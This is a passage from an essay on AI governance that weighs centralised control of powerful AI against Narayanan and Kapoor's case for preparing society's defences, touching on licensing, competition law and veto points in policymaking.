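Spreading control over AI could increase other risks. If each of ten developers independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. With two developers, it is about 2%. If there were fewer developers, each might also feel less competitive pressure to cut corners, and a government could protect two sets of powerful models from theft more easily than ten. These are serious reasons to accept some centralisation, especially for models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

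Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such control would be brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and rivals catch up within months. A government that wanted to keep dangerous AI abilities from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, license new releases and perhaps control where researchers work. It would need to extend these powers with each new technology, and one cheaper training method could still make them ineffective.

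They would rather have society prepare for capable AI to spread. Hospitals and power companies would get help finding flaws in their software, and firms that make synthetic DNA would screen their orders more carefully. These defences work wherever an attack comes from and don't require anyone to control who may use AI. They may not be enough against a weapon that spreads faster than people can respond, and then even a few months' delay could be valuable.

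Another possibility is a single project with control divided inside it. A reader's comment on *Falling AI Costs and the Proliferation of Offensive* compares this with nuclear weapons, which a government can own without any one official being able to use them freely, provided the chain of command is wide enough. But a chain of command consists of people, and AI could replace many of them. Narayanan opposes any such project. In the *Capitalisn't* podcast episode *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI with Arvind Narayanan*, he called talk of a Manhattan Project for advanced AI "deeply misguided" and agreed that a merging of government and technology companies was worrying.

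Developers could also slow down together without merging, and Swenson reports that some of their chief executives support slower development. But competition law discourages rivals from agreeing to delay their products. If they needed a government's permission to do so, the government could ask for something in return.

The law that Hashim expects would have a similar effect. Developers would need approval to release their most powerful models, which spreads power. But officials could use that approval to reward obedient developers and punish others, so much would depend on who grants it and whether a court can review a refusal.

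Preparing society for AI also has a political drawback. Narayanan and Kapoor blame weak American policymaking partly on decades of accumulating veto points, where somebody can block a decision. Removing some of them would help a government protect hospitals sooner, but the government would then need fewer people's agreement, and some of those people prevent bad laws. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.
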